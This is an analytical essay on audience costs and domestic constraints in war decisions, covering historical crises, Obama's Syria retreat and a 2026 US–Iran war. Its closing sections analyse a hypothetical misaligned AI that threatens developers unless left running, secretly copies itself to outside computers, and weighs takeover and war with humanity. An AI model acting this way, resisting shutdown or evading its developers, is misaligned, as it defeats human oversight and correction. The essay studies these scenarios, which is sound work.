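The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012), which covers about a dozen great-power crises. He argued that democratic leaders avoid statements that would commit them, that their opponents pay little attention when they do commit, and that other factors explain the outcomes better. He chose crises that involved at least one democracy and ended without war. These cases are suited to studying why one side gave way, but they can't show how often leaders have gone to war because of their own threats.

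Slantchev (2012) defended the theory in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, pointing out that leaders who take care to avoid public commitments must believe that breaking one would hurt them. He also saw a contradiction in Trachtenberg's case, in which leaders avoid commitments and their opponents ignore them. Leaders have a reason to avoid commitments only if the commitments really bind them, and in that case their opponents have no good reason to ignore the commitments.

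The reply is persuasive, but leaders could have other reasons to be cautious about public threats. A public threat can provoke the opponent, make it harder for him to concede or draw in other countries, as Slantchev accepts. There is also no contradiction if a commitment binds a leader at home but foreigners don't notice it. That is a plausible reading of Khrushchev's behaviour, and a domestic penalty that foreigners don't see makes war more likely.

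Slantchev also found evidence in Trachtenberg's own cases that leaders sometimes can't avoid being bound by their public commitments. In 1898, when French and British forces confronted each other at Fashoda on the Nile, the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, had to publish his diplomatic correspondence to satisfy an angry public, and he could not then make even minor concessions. Snyder and Borghard argue instead that Salisbury's public commitment added little to the pressure on him, because the public and the cabinet were already demanding firmness.

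Germany in 1911 is a better case for the theory. The foreign secretary, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, made threats over Morocco that stirred up nationalist feeling, and the government suffered serious political damage at home when it accepted what Germans saw as a humiliating defeat. It still retreated, so the prospect of that damage was not enough to make it fight.

Slantchev argued that findings about democracies miss the core of the theory, because its logic holds for any leader who faces high audience costs. But in his book *Military Threats* (2011), he wrote that in practice leaders have hardly any means of locking themselves in.

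### A leader who didn't see it coming

The selection argument assumes that leaders foresee the penalty. In *Politics, audience costs, and signalling*, Schlesinger and Levy (2021) argued that they often don't, using the British prime minister Lord Palmerston as an example.

In July 1863 Palmerston told Parliament that anyone who attacked Denmark would find that Denmark was not alone. In February 1864 Prussian and Austrian armies invaded the disputed duchies of Schleswig and Holstein, and Britain did nothing. That July the House of Lords passed a motion of censure, and a similar motion narrowly failed in the Commons. Palmerston stayed in office until his death the following year, but he and his successor, Lord John Russell, became more cautious abroad.

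Schlesinger and Levy also stress that the threat divided British politicians, including members of Palmerston's own party, before he abandoned it. The disagreement made the threat less believable and helped prevent him from carrying it out. Such opposition is a belligerence cost, which he would have faced even if he had followed through.

If leaders learn about audience costs only by incurring them, the selection argument is weaker, and historians should have found more leaders who blundered into heavy penalties. One Victorian case can't show how common such ignorance is, and modern leaders can learn from opinion polls and a long record of other people's mistakes. Ignorance also makes a trap more likely, since a leader who doesn't foresee the penalty for retreat has no reason to word the threat carefully.

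### Obama's red line

President Obama's retreat over Syria in 2013 comes close to the test that Snyder and Borghard wanted. In August 2012 he said the use of chemical weapons in Syria's civil war would cross a "red line" and change his calculations. A year later a nerve gas attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and the American government blamed the Syrian army. On 31 August 2013 Obama announced he had decided to strike but would first ask Congress to approve. Congress seemed likely to refuse, and in September Obama accepted a Russian proposal that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead.

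A Gallup poll in early September found 36% of the public in favour of the strike and 51% against. After the deal, a Pew Research Center poll found that 67% approved of Obama's decision to delay the strikes and pursue diplomacy. More people disapproved than approved of how he had handled Syria, so the red line may have caused the kind of disapproval that surveys measure. If so, that disapproval did not spread to his overall approval, which stayed in the mid-forties that month.

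Obama's threat still seems to have pushed him toward war. The war had already killed about 100,000 people without bringing him close to ordering an attack, but he came close within ten days of the breach of his red line. His officials argued that American credibility was at stake, and critics, including his former defence secretary Leon Panetta, later said that backing down had damaged it. Obama defended the decision in an interview with Jeffrey Goldberg (*The Obama Doctrine*, 2016), saying that proving a willingness to drop bombs was about the worst reason to drop them. The pressure came much more from officials and foreign policy experts, who worried about how other governments would react, than from voters.

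The case is less clear than it looks. Obama had said that chemical weapons would change his calculations, but he had not promised an attack. The deal also let him claim that the threat had worked, and Syria did hand over the stockpile it declared. Public opinion had shifted as well. In April 2013, 45% of Pew respondents favoured military action if a chemical attack were confirmed, and 31% opposed it. Support fell once the strike became a real prospect. Obama's retreat therefore fits Schultz's argument, because by September most of the people who could have punished him for backing down wanted him to back down.

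## Do constituencies push leaders toward war or hold them back?

A constituency, the people whose support a leader needs to keep power, can push the leader toward war or away from it, whatever the leader has said. Obama's retreat from his threat to strike Syria, for example, suited most voters.

### Coalitions that want more than any member does

Jack Snyder, who later examined audience costs with Borghard, asked in *Myths of Empire* (1991) why some great powers keep expanding until their rivals unite against them. He argued that a narrow group can gain from a policy that harms the country, because the group gets the benefit while the harm is spread across everyone. When several such groups share power, each supports the others' projects in return for support for its own, which is called logrolling.

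Suppose a government depends on the army, the navy and a colonial lobby, and each wants a project worth 6 to it. Each project does 9 in harm to the country through taxes and new enemies. Each group bears 1 of that harm, and the rest of the population bears the other 6. If the groups agree to back all three projects, each gains 6 from its own project and loses 3 from the three combined, for a net gain of 3, while everyone else loses 18. The country is worse off by 9, but a group that left the deal would lose its own project.

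Snyder's leading example was Germany before 1914. Landowners wanted tariffs on grain, which antagonised Russia. Heavy industry and the navy wanted a battle fleet, which antagonised Britain. The army wanted plans for a rapid offensive, which threatened France. Together, these policies gave Germany more enemies than any one group would have chosen.

The coalition also had to persuade taxpayers, so its politicians told them that only expansion could keep the country safe. Snyder argued that such stories later limited the politicians who told them, because a public that has learned to fear encirclement resents compromise. He expected less overexpansion in democracies, where taxpayers can vote against it, and in states run by a small group with a stake in the whole country. His case studies of Germany, Japan, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States show how logrolling could shape policy,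 but five countries are too few to show how often it causes wars. Germany's position between France and Russia would also have worried any government, with or without logrolling.

### When a rival's words make compromise look like surrender

A foreign leader can also harden a constituency. In *A Preference for War* (2016), Gottfried and Trager tested this on 2,500 American adults in the summer of 2012. Everyone read that the United States and Russia both claimed a resource-rich area of the Arctic. In one version, the Russian leader called for negotiations. In the other, he said the area was Russia's by right and that Russia would make others respect its rights "on the battlefield" if talks failed.

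The dispute then ended in one of 13 ways. Eleven were peaceful agreements that gave the United States from none to all of the territory, in steps of 10%. The other two were wars that killed about 1,500 troops on each side and gave the winner all of the territory. Respondents said whether they approved of how the president had handled the situation.

| Outcome | Approval after moderate Russian words | Approval after aggressive Russian words |
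|---|---|---|
| Agreement giving the United States less than half | 38% | 32% |
| War won | 28% | 46% |
| War lost | about 24% | about 18% |

The difference in the last row could be due to chance. The other two are clearer, and they give a president a reason to fight that has nothing to do with his own promises. After the aggressive statement, a war with even odds of victory would earn him about 32% approval on average. Gottfried and Trager calculated that war was more popular than a settlement giving the United States 20% of the territory if the chance of winning was at least 40%, but more popular than a 30% share only if the chance was above 81%. After the moderate statement, every possible settlement was more popular than war, even one that gave Russia everything.

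This fits Quek and Johnston's finding that American threats risked hardening Chinese public opinion. Fearon's model leaves out this drawback of public threats.

The same voters discouraged leaders from taking more than half the territory. Approval peaked at 80% when the two countries split it equally, and fell to 66% when the United States got more. But voters disliked getting less than half so much that they could make a leader gamble. A guaranteed 40% share earned 51% approval, and getting nothing earned 29%. A gamble with a four-in-five chance of half the territory and a one-in-five chance of nothing also averages 40% of the territory, but its average approval is about 70%. Fearon's argument that a peaceful settlement always exists assumes that leaders don't like such gambles.

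The experiment relied on a short invented story, a common weakness, and had only about 100 people in each of its 26 groups. The increase in support for a successful war came almost entirely from Democrats, whose approval rose by more than 40 points after the aggressive statement, while Republican approval stayed at about 55%. Foreign hostility seems to have raised support mainly by persuading people who would otherwise have disliked the war.

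In *Domestic Political Survival and International Conflict*, Baliga, Lucca and Sjöström built a model in which voters can both push leaders toward war and hold them back. Leaders of full and limited democracies risk losing power if they don't stand up to a foreign threat. Only in a full democracy does the typical voter also punish a leader for attacking a country that isn't hostile. Leaders of limited democracies therefore have less reason to hold back, and data on conflicts from 1816 to 2000 suggest that they are more aggressive than leaders of full democracies. By the same logic, voters in a full democracy stop restraining their leader once they see the other country as hostile.

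### Leaders who gamble to survive

A constituency that wants peace can still prolong a war if it removes leaders who lose. Downs and Rocke explained how in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (1994). Voters know less than their leader about the chances of winning, so they judge him by results. Fear of removal after a defeat discourages him from starting reckless wars, but once a war is going badly, a leader who expects to lose office anyway has less reason to stop.

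Suppose a country would lose 30 by settling a losing war now. If it fights on, it has a 20% chance of a victory worth 20 and an 80% chance of a defeat that loses it 60, for an average loss of 44, so it should settle. Its leader values office at 100, feels half of the country's losses and will lose office unless he wins. Settling is worth −15 to him. Fighting on is worth −2, because his share of the average loss is 22 but a 20% chance of keeping office is worth 20. He therefore fights on, and would do so even if he had never threatened anybody. Voters could change his mind by promising to forgive a settlement, but then he would have had less reason to avoid a bad war in the first place.

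Hein Goemans, in *War and Punishment* (2000), argued that the choice also depends on what happens to leaders after they lose power. Democratic leaders who lose a war usually lose only their jobs, and a dictator with a strong police force can survive a small defeat. Regimes in between exclude much of the population from power but can't fully repress it, so their leaders may face exile, prison or death after even a modest defeat. Because a disastrous defeat can hardly be worse for them, they have reason to gamble on a victory large enough to buy off their opponents. Goemans used this to explain why Germany's leaders raised their war aims during the First World War when their prospects worsened.

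About 8% of leaders who leave office by regular means, such as an election, suffer exile, jail or death, compared with about 80% of those who lose office by irregular means, such as a coup.

Debs and Goemans, in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (2010), applied the same reasoning to how wars begin. A leader is more willing to make concessions for peace when the outcome of the dispute has little effect on his hold on office and when losing office isn't too painful. Suppose giving up a province raises a prime minister's chance of losing office by 10 percentage points, and she rates losing office as a loss of 20. Her expected loss is 2, in addition to the province itself. If the same concession raises a general's chance by 30 points, and he rates losing office as a loss of 90 because his successors may shoot him, his expected loss is 27, so he will fight over stakes that she would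 concede.

Debs and Goemans report that their theory predicts which kinds of nondemocratic regime become involved in wars. It also offers an explanation for why democracies rarely fight each other. Fearon expected democratic leaders to find it harder to retreat because they face stronger audiences, while Debs and Goemans expected them to find it easier to make concessions because they have less to fear from losing office. Both can be right, since Fearon wrote about leaders who had already escalated in public.

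How much a war's outcome affects a leader also depends on whether voters and elites blame him for entering the war, according to *War outcomes and leader tenure*. The outcome affects how long a blamed leader stays in power if domestic institutions make it possible to remove him, as they do in democracies and some autocracies. Defeat doesn't shorten the tenure of autocrats who are harder to remove. A new leader who inherits a losing war should therefore find it easier to end than the leader who started it.

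### Do publics support preventive war?

Randall Schweller argued in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) that only nondemocratic states start preventive wars against rising rivals. In his account, a declining democracy looks for allies if the rising state is authoritarian and comes to terms with it if it is a fellow democracy. One reason to expect this is that voters would face the deaths and taxes of a preventive war at once, while the danger lies in the future and may never arrive.

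In *Preventive War and Democratic Politics*, Levy (2008) challenged the view that democracies avoid preventive wars. The dispute depends partly on how to classify wars with several motives. Levy later wrote in a commentary that power is the main issue in a preventive war and specific conflicts of interest are secondary. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 fits this description if fear of Iraq's future weapons drove the decision, but fits it less well if the main aim was to remove a hostile ruler.

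Leaders can also present a preventive war as self-defence. Hurley argues in *Does U.S. public opinion support President Trump on the war in Iran?* that Americans have been more willing to support force when they see it as a response to a clear threat than when it aims to topple a government. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Bush administration spent six months making a defensive case for war, and public support lasted nearly a year. This suggests that a democratic public may support a preventive war without thinking of it as one.

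Americans' support for military action against Iran in early 2026 depended heavily on what pollsters asked. Three days before the United States attacked, a CBS poll found that 51% of Americans would favour military action to stop Iran from producing nuclear weapons. Within days of the attack, only 27% approved of the strikes, although the government gave Iran's nuclear programme as a main reason for them. Both figures are from *Trump, the polls, and the war with Iran* (2026), an analysis by the London think tank Chatham House. The CBS question mentioned a benefit of military action but no drawbacks, so people could support the aim without supporting the war that followed.

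### Iran in 2026

The Iran war is a useful case for comparing how a leader's words and a constituency influence a decision to go to war. President Trump made a public threat, did not act on it, and then attacked eight weeks later, while most of the public opposed war.

On 2 January 2026, during mass protests in Iran, Trump wrote on social media that the United States was "locked and loaded" and would come to the protesters' rescue if the government killed them. Human rights groups then reported that the crackdown had killed thousands. Trump told the protesters help was on its way, but in mid-January he said the killing was stopping, and he held off. The same day, Quinnipiac University published a poll in which 70% of Americans opposed new strikes on Iranian targets and 18% supported them. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's promise to Iranian protesters poses significant political risks* reported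 both.

The United States kept up military pressure, moving an aircraft carrier group near Iranian waters in January and a second before the last round of talks. Rathbun (2026), drawing on her experience of nuclear diplomacy at the State Department, writes in *Failure of US‑Iran talks was all‑too predictable* that Iran wanted to discuss only its nuclear programme. Trump also demanded limits on its missiles and an end to its support for armed groups in the region. The sides met on 17 and 26 February without reaching a deal. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

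Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for much of the Gulf's oil, and the war soon centred on it. On 5 April Trump threatened to bomb Iran's bridges and power plants, then set a deadline of 8 p.m. on 7 April. On the morning of the deadline he wrote that "a whole civilization will die tonight". At 6:32 p.m. he announced a two-week ceasefire. According to TheWrap's *Trump's Iran Ultimatum Turns Apocalyptic Threat Into Prime-Time Spectacle* (2026), he had extended deadlines or pulled back so often that critics used the acronym TACO, for "Trump always chickens out".

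The ceasefire did not bring a settlement. Shortly before the November midterm elections, Trump raised the possibility of new strikes (CBS News, *Trump suggests more attacks on Iran after Ayatollah warns against resuming war*). After the elections, he said he was keeping the war at a "status quo" but that the military was "locked and loaded", the phrase he had used in January (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. keeping Iran war at "status quo"*).

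In late November, Trump suggested that Iran had until the new year to agree to a deal (CBS News, *Trump says he's giving Iran "a chance to be smart"*). In early December, he said that the United States no longer needed an agreement and would keep up its naval blockade of Iranian ports for as long as necessary (CBS News, *Iran vows to break stalemate in 9-month war*), which left the deadline without a purpose before it arrived.

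Public opinion barely moved in Trump's favour. After American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, support for using force there rose from 21% to 40% within weeks, and from 43% to 78% among Republicans. Hurley found no comparable rally for the war with Iran. More Americans opposed that war than supported it before it began, and opponents became a clear majority during the six weeks of bombing. Trump gave a televised address on 1 April, but political scientists would have warned him to expect little from it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *President Trump's Iran Address Left Critical Questions Unanswered* (2026), because there is little evidence that presidential speeches change public opinion.

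On 3 November Democrats won control of the House and the Senate, as The Indian Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026) reported. In an ABC News poll of voters, 62% said the United States had made the wrong decision by using force against Iran. The war was crucial to the vote of 34%, while 49% cited the cost of living and 55% cited government corruption. Vice President JD Vance nevertheless blamed the war for the Republicans' defeat. Trump called Vance's assessment "largely true" but said he would have done nothing differently, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran war, Israel ties* (2026).

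CBS News (2026) attributed the Democratic victory mainly to the economy. The two explanations overlap, because the war had raised fuel prices.

### Did the January threat lead to the attack?

Some observers expected the January threat to make it hard for Trump to back down. Edmund Fitton-Brown, a former British ambassador to Yemen, told the Washington Examiner that Trump would "have to follow through" or damage his reputation as Obama had over Syria. A conservative commentator predicted that Trump would strike soon because there was "too much forward momentum". Trump struck six weeks later. The threat also had military consequences, since Rathbun describes the January carrier deployment as a signal of support for the protesters.

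But in January most Americans didn't want Trump to carry out his threat to act if Iran killed protesters. Iran killed them, and he waited. By the time he attacked, the protests had died down. In Madhani and Boak (2026), *A month before Iran strikes, Trump told Iranian protesters help was on the way*, officials justified the attack by saying that Iran wanted enriched uranium for a weapon and had stalled in the talks. None of the officials quoted gave the January promise as a reason. After the attack, Trump did tell Iranians that this was their best chance to take back their country. That recalls the promise, but it isn't evidence that he attacked to keep it.

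Once talks had failed, Trump might have attacked Iran in February even if he had made no threat in January. Aaron David Miller, a former government adviser on the Middle East, told Madhani and Boak that Trump had taken several provocative steps against Iran "without cost or consequence to him", including killing General Qassem Soleimani in 2020 and bombing Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The capture of Maduro may also have encouraged him.

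Rathbun's account of the talks includes public commitments, though not the one to the protesters. Both governments had publicly stated incompatible red lines. This resembles the situation Leventoğlu and Tarar modelled, in which each negotiator limits what he can accept and both end up worse off. But the resemblance is incomplete without evidence that either leader feared punishment at home for compromising. They may have preferred no deal to the one on offer.

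The January threat could also have contributed to the war through the military buildup that followed. Jonathan Schanzer, of a hawkish Washington think tank, told Madhani and Boak that the delay gave the administration time to assemble ships and aircraft, which Trump hoped would make Khamenei give way. Khamenei did not, and the forces were then in place for an attack. This explanation is plausible, but it depends on the buildup making an attack easier, not on the threat making retreat more embarrassing.

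Failed bargaining, by a president who had suffered little from his earlier attacks, explains the war better than lock-in does. The evidence for this is still limited, because much of it comes from unnamed officials who had reason to blame Iran for the failure of the talks, and from analysts who were not present.

### Did voters restrain the president?

Voters did not prevent the February attack, but they may have influenced other decisions. In 2019 Trump called off a strike on Iran after it shot down an American drone. Chatham House reports that the broadcaster Tucker Carlson apparently convinced him by warning that a war would ruin his chances of re-election. In 2026 he was in his second term and could not run again. The contrast fits the idea that voters restrain a leader who still needs them. The comparison is imperfect, because in the years between he had also learned that he could strike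 Iran without serious consequences.

The January pause coincided with a poll showing overwhelming opposition to strikes, but no reporting shows that the poll influenced Trump. He said he paused because the killing was stopping. Chatham House's *Trump has an incentive to strike a deal with Iran* (2026), published three days after the April ceasefire was announced, argued that rising prices and the coming midterms gave him good reason to end the fighting, but this doesn't establish why he stopped. Most of his core supporters still backed the war, so any pressure to stop probably came from other voters, financial markets or the war itself.

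The April deadline is much stronger evidence against lock-in. Trump had said what he would do and when, which should have produced a heavy inconsistency cost, but he stepped back less than 90 minutes before the deadline. Three days later Iran still controlled the strait. One explanation is that his audience no longer treated his threats as commitments. Jeremy Boreing, a conservative commentator, said that people alarmed by the ultimatum had failed to recognise a negotiating tactic. Supporters who think this way won't punish a retreat, but a threat they don't take literally also gives Iran less reason to concede.

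Trump could also present ending the war as a success. In March, Chatham House suggested that his shifting war aims might let him declare victory if the costs grew. On 9 November he said the United States had "won", while his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, reported no progress in talks, according to Euronews' *Trump says US has ‘won’ Iran war as Rubio reports no progress in talks* (2026).

Hurley argues that public opinion limits what a president can sustain but doesn't dictate what he does. This fits the record better than the claim that voters controlled the war, since Trump started it against their wishes and kept the blockade after they had punished his party. But an election can restrain even a leader who doesn't mind what voters think. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027 and will probably refuse to authorise more money for the war, though Trump has said the United States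 would be "okay" without it.

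## Would an AI with no constituency be free of these pressures?

Even a president in his last term has a party that voters can punish. A misaligned AI acting alone would have no party, voters or generals whose support it could lose by backing down, so it would face no audience cost in the sense that applies to human leaders. But it would also have nobody to restrain it, and it could not convince an opponent that it was serious by putting such support at risk. These claims rest on argument, because the experiments so far either cast language models as human leaders or test whether they stick to statements with much lower stakes than a threat of war.

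### Developers would welcome a retreat

An audience can punish a retreat only if it saw the commitment. An AI preparing to seize control would have good reason to keep quiet, because its developers could retrain it or switch it off if they knew. If it decided the attempt was too risky and gave up, it would have broken no public promise.

Suppose instead that the system openly threatens to destroy a company's records unless its developers leave it running. They refuse, and it does nothing. The developers have seen both the threat and the retreat. They can punish the system, and coordination is easy because one company controls it. The system may well want to avoid punishment, because it can't pursue its goals once somebody has changed or deleted them. But the developers don't want to punish it for backing down. They were the target of the threat as well as its audience, and they are relieved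 that the system didn't act. They would punish it for making the threat, and more harshly for carrying it out.

The system would therefore bear a belligerence cost without an inconsistency cost, much like an American president who threatens tariffs and then drops them. Suppose the developers retrain any system that makes a threat and delete any system that carries one out, and the system rates retraining as a loss of 40 and deletion as a loss of 100. Once it has made a threat, it loses 60 less by backing down than by carrying the threat out, whereas a prime minister whose public hates broken threats loses by backing down.

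This reversal depends on the developers treating a system that stops better than one that continues. Imagine a system that has secretly begun copying itself to outside computers and could still stop. Stopping and returning to its normal work is worth 60 to it. Continuing offers a 10% chance of a success worth 200 and otherwise ends in deletion, worth 0, for an average of 20. If nobody will find traces of what it has done, it does better to stop. If it thinks the chance that the developers will find them and delete it is above two thirds, stopping is worth less than 20 and it does better to continue. It is then like a leader who will lose office whether or not he settles a losing war. Developers could promise leniency to any system that stops and reports itself, but that would make it less risky to start copying itself.

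Fearon's contest of endurance gives the clearest case that an AI without an audience would be more peaceful. Suppose an AI replaces State B in the earlier example, so that B's audience cost stays at zero while State A's rises by 2 a day. The AI never comes to prefer war to retreat. A knows this and holds out, so the AI gives up the prize and there is no war. When B's audience cost rose by 1 a day, a third of the crises that got past the first day ended in war.

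But that example assumes that both sides would rather give up the prize at the start than fight for it, which may not be true of a misaligned AI. If conceding means that its developers will replace its goals with their own, the AI may prefer to fight from the first day, even with no audience pushing it toward war.

### Why human groups hold back

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the restraints on humans and AIs in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a chapter that Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* summarises. He asked why a group with a large enough technological lead to take over the world might choose not to. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann both argued for threatening or launching a first strike on the Soviet Union, but the United States did neither.

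One of Bostrom's reasons is that people and governments value extra resources less the more they already have. A state will not usually stake all its territory on a 10% chance of having ten times as much, even though the bet breaks even on average. An AI might value the last unit of resources as highly as the first, which would make it more willing to take such risks. People also follow moral rules, settle for what is good enough, or fear that a seizure of power will turn out badly, as revolutions often do. Conquest also consumes a lot of resources, though Bostrom thought that a sufficiently advanced attacker might disarm everyone else without using many.

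Another reason is that conspirators have to fear each other. Suppose a hundred people could seize power, and any sixty of them could do it and exclude the rest. Thirty-five of the sixty could then exclude the other twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five could do the same again. All hundred have reason to keep to the existing rules, because none can be sure of being among the last twenty. An AI that is a single agent doesn't have this problem. Bostrom's point is weaker if the AI consists of many running copies that might disagree.

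Audience costs don't appear among these reasons. Bostrom was explaining what stops people from attacking, and he treats the colleagues a leader depends on as a source of caution. Voters can also restrain a leader. In Gottfried and Trager's experiment, approval of the president fell when the United States took more than half of the disputed Arctic territory. An AI with no supporters could take everything without losing anyone's approval.

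An AI without a constituency would thus lose both a pressure towards war and a pressure against it, and losing the pressure against war probably matters more. Audience costs arise only after a public threat, and historians have found almost no leaders who were trapped into war by a threat they had made. Fear of removal after a defeat can discourage a leader from starting a war whether or not he has threatened anyone. This fear is an unreliable restraint, as the attack on Iran showed, but it affects many more decisions than audience costs do.

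### Would a settlement be harder to reach?

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applied Fearon's bargaining model to AIs with roughly human abilities and goals that conflict with ours. He argued that such AIs could fight a war without a government, as one powerful system, a group of identical systems or a loose guerrilla movement. He left out competition between interest groups within a state and assumed that both sides would mostly act rationally, so the causes of war he identified don't depend on either side having an audience.

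The first is disagreement about who would win. In Goldstein's version of the model, war destroys a share *d* of the resources in dispute and the winner takes what is left. Both sides can prefer a deal to war only if their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to less than 1/(1 − *d*). If war would destroy 20% of the resources, the estimates must total less than 125%. Goldstein expects many people to assume that AIs will always be docile and to put humanity's chance of winning at 100%. In this example, a settlement would then be possible only if the AI put its own chance below 25%.

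He gives several reasons why the two sides' estimates could differ widely. Scores on AI tests don't translate into odds of winning a war, there has been no war between humans and AIs to learn from, and researchers can't fully see how a trained system reaches its decisions. Humans and AIs may also draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

A human leader who privately expects to win can show it by risking a public threat. An AI that no one would punish for bluffing can't show its confidence with a threat unless it finds another way to bind itself.

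How much this matters depends on what else the AI can do. In the earlier example of a defender and a challenger, war was most likely when the defender sent no signal and least likely when it immediately took an expensive, visible step. An AI that could do the same would leave both sides at less risk of war than a leader with an angry public. But an AI that relies on secrecy can't easily do so. If it proved that it could break into a power grid, for instance, engineers would fix the weakness it had used.

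Goldstein's second cause is that neither side can trust the other's promises when their relative power is changing. He treats AIs as the rising side, because more data and computing power make them more capable, sometimes in sudden jumps, and because they may help improve themselves. But an individual system that expects its developers to replace it is on the declining side. Some compromises would also shift power. Accepting an off switch would weaken an AI in every later dispute, while being allowed some self-improvement would strengthen it.

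An audience can help here by punishing broken promises. In the earlier province example, B would have accepted a permanent 65% share, but A could cut B's share to a value of 1 once A had grown. Breaking the deal would gain A 5.5. If A's public would punish its leader by more than 5.5 for this, B could rely on the deal and have no reason to attack. Levy and colleagues found that Americans do punish a president who promises peace and then goes to war, though less than one who abandons a threat. An AI with no constituency would have nobody to punish it for breaking such a deal.

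Human governments would still have constituencies, but those constituencies may not make a government's promises to an AI more believable. Goldstein warns that leaders might blame AIs for lost jobs and start a conflict to distract from other problems. A public that resents AIs could punish its leader for keeping a bargain with one.

Goldstein's third cause concerns how far a war would spread. Enemies often limit a war at obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians, because each side has something to lose if the other ignores them. AIs may have no civilians or cities, in which case humans would have nothing comparable to spare in return for the safety of their own people. In Goldstein's illustration, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3.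 Each side should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

One of his proposals is to give AIs a constituency of their own, by letting them take part in existing democracies or by founding a democratic AI state. He bases this on the finding that democracies almost never fight each other. If democracies avoid war because their leaders have little to fear from losing office, as Debs and Goemans suggest, then AI leaders would also need to be able to lose power safely. If democracies avoid war because voters restrain their leaders, that restraint may disappear once voters see the other side as hostile, as Baliga and colleagues found.

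### Do models weigh domestic support?

Language models learn from text written by people, including a great deal about leaders, voters and wars, so they may treat public support as important even though they have no public of their own. *The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025) tested which factors push a model towards war. Other researchers have put language models through complete war games, but this study used short scenarios to separate the effect of each factor.

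In each of five scenarios, Chupilkin told OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini that it led a nuclear-armed power and asked how likely it was, on a scale from 0 to 100, to order an invasion within a month. The scenarios were a preemptive war, a humanitarian intervention, a war over a sphere of influence, an attack on a separatist island and the defence of a partner. He varied seven facts, each with a high and a low value, which gave 128 combinations per scenario. He ran each combination 100 times, for 64,000 answers in all.

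The average score was 35, and about a fifth of the answers were above 50. The table shows how much each change moved the score on average.

| Change in the scenario | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Domestic support for war is 65%, not 25% | +25.6 |
| Chance of a quick victory is at least 70%, not at most 30% | +22.9 |
| International condemnation is universal, not limited | −8.9 |
| At least 10,000 of the invader's troops die, not at most 1,000 | −7.6 |
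| The economy shrinks by at least 5%, not at most 2% | −6.5 |
| At least 10,000 civilians die, not at most 5,000 | −5.7 |
| The window of opportunity is closing soon, not stable for a year | +1.1 |

In Chupilkin's estimates, each cost had between about a fifth and two fifths of the effect of domestic support or likely victory, though he described it as around half. All four costs together would slightly outweigh strong domestic support. The small effect of civilian deaths worried him, but the scenarios only doubled those deaths while multiplying military deaths by ten.

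Losses also mattered more when the public supported the war. Heavy military losses lowered the score by 10.4 points when support was high and by 4.8 when it was low. Chupilkin contrasted this with the common view that popular leaders can safely ignore casualties. He also suggested a simpler explanation, that low support had already lowered the score so much that other factors could not lower it much further.

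The closing window is the fact closest to the motive for preventive war. Across all scenarios, its effect was too small to distinguish confidently from chance. The effect was clearer, though still under 2 points, when domestic support was low or victory was likely.

Other models reacted differently when Chupilkin repeated the sphere-of-influence scenario. GPT-4o almost never favoured invasion, with an average score of 2. Claude Sonnet 3.5 averaged 39, and a closing window raised its score by 19 points, about as much as strong domestic support did. A high chance of victory lowered Sonnet's score by 8 points, which is hard to explain and suggests that it may have misunderstood the scenario. Chupilkin concluded that the main influences were remarkably consistent across models, but this holds better for domestic support than for the closing window. Developers have since replaced all of these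 models with far more capable ones, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

The experiment shows that a model playing a president considers what voters want, but the model itself has no audience. Nobody could remove it from office, and a misaligned AI pursuing its own goals would have no approval figure to consult. The experiment doesn't test audience costs for the president being played either, although Chupilkin cited Fearon when he chose the variable. That variable, support for a war, is a form of constituency pressure, and none of the scenarios mentioned a public threat that the leader could back down from.

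### Do models stick to what they have said?

Some leaders try to stay consistent with what they have said even when they are in no danger of losing office. If an AI system had the same tendency, issuing a threat could make it harder for the system to back down, even without an audience.

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, found pressure of this kind in 22 open models. He asked each model a yes-or-no question, such as whether chess is a sport, and supplied an answer as though the model had given it. He then asked a related question, such as whether chess is physically demanding. The supplied answer changed the model's answer to the second question, though nobody had asked the model to be consistent.

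Armstrong traced most of the effect to a single pattern in each model's internal activity. When he removed that pattern, at most 17% of the effect remained. In 18 of the 19 models trained to follow instructions, the removal barely harmed the model's ability to predict ordinary text, although in two models it changed some answers to separate questions. A developer might therefore be able to remove this kind of consistency with little other damage, which no government can do with its public. But opinions about chess are very different from threats, and a small shift in a yes-or-no answer doesn't show that a model would fight to keep its word.

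Evidence on how models change their moral positions is a little closer to audience costs. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas and recorded each model's preferred answer on a seven-point scale. They then repeated each dilemma with a false note saying the model had previously chosen a different point on the scale. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-2.5 switched to the invented answer in 80% to 100% of cases. The other five models, most of them newer, switched in only 12% to 42%. GPT-4o switched 91% of the time when the invented answer was attributed to itself, 44% when it was attributed to the user and 17% when it was attributed to another AI.

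Wang and Koch then argued for the model's original preference. Seven of the eight models still kept between 26% and 47% of their switched answers, which Wang and Koch compared to the way people defend positions they have committed to. But the second prompt repeated the claim that the invented answer was the model's own, which weakens the comparison. The lower rates in newer models suggest that models may be becoming less influenced by their supposed past statements, though the sample is too small to separate the effect of a model's age from that of its ability.

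*Kernels of Selfhood* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's attitudes moved towards the position of an essay it had been induced to write, and moved more when it was told it had chosen freely which side to take. People do the same, and psychologists usually attribute this to the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs. A language model may have learned the pattern from human writing without any such discomfort.

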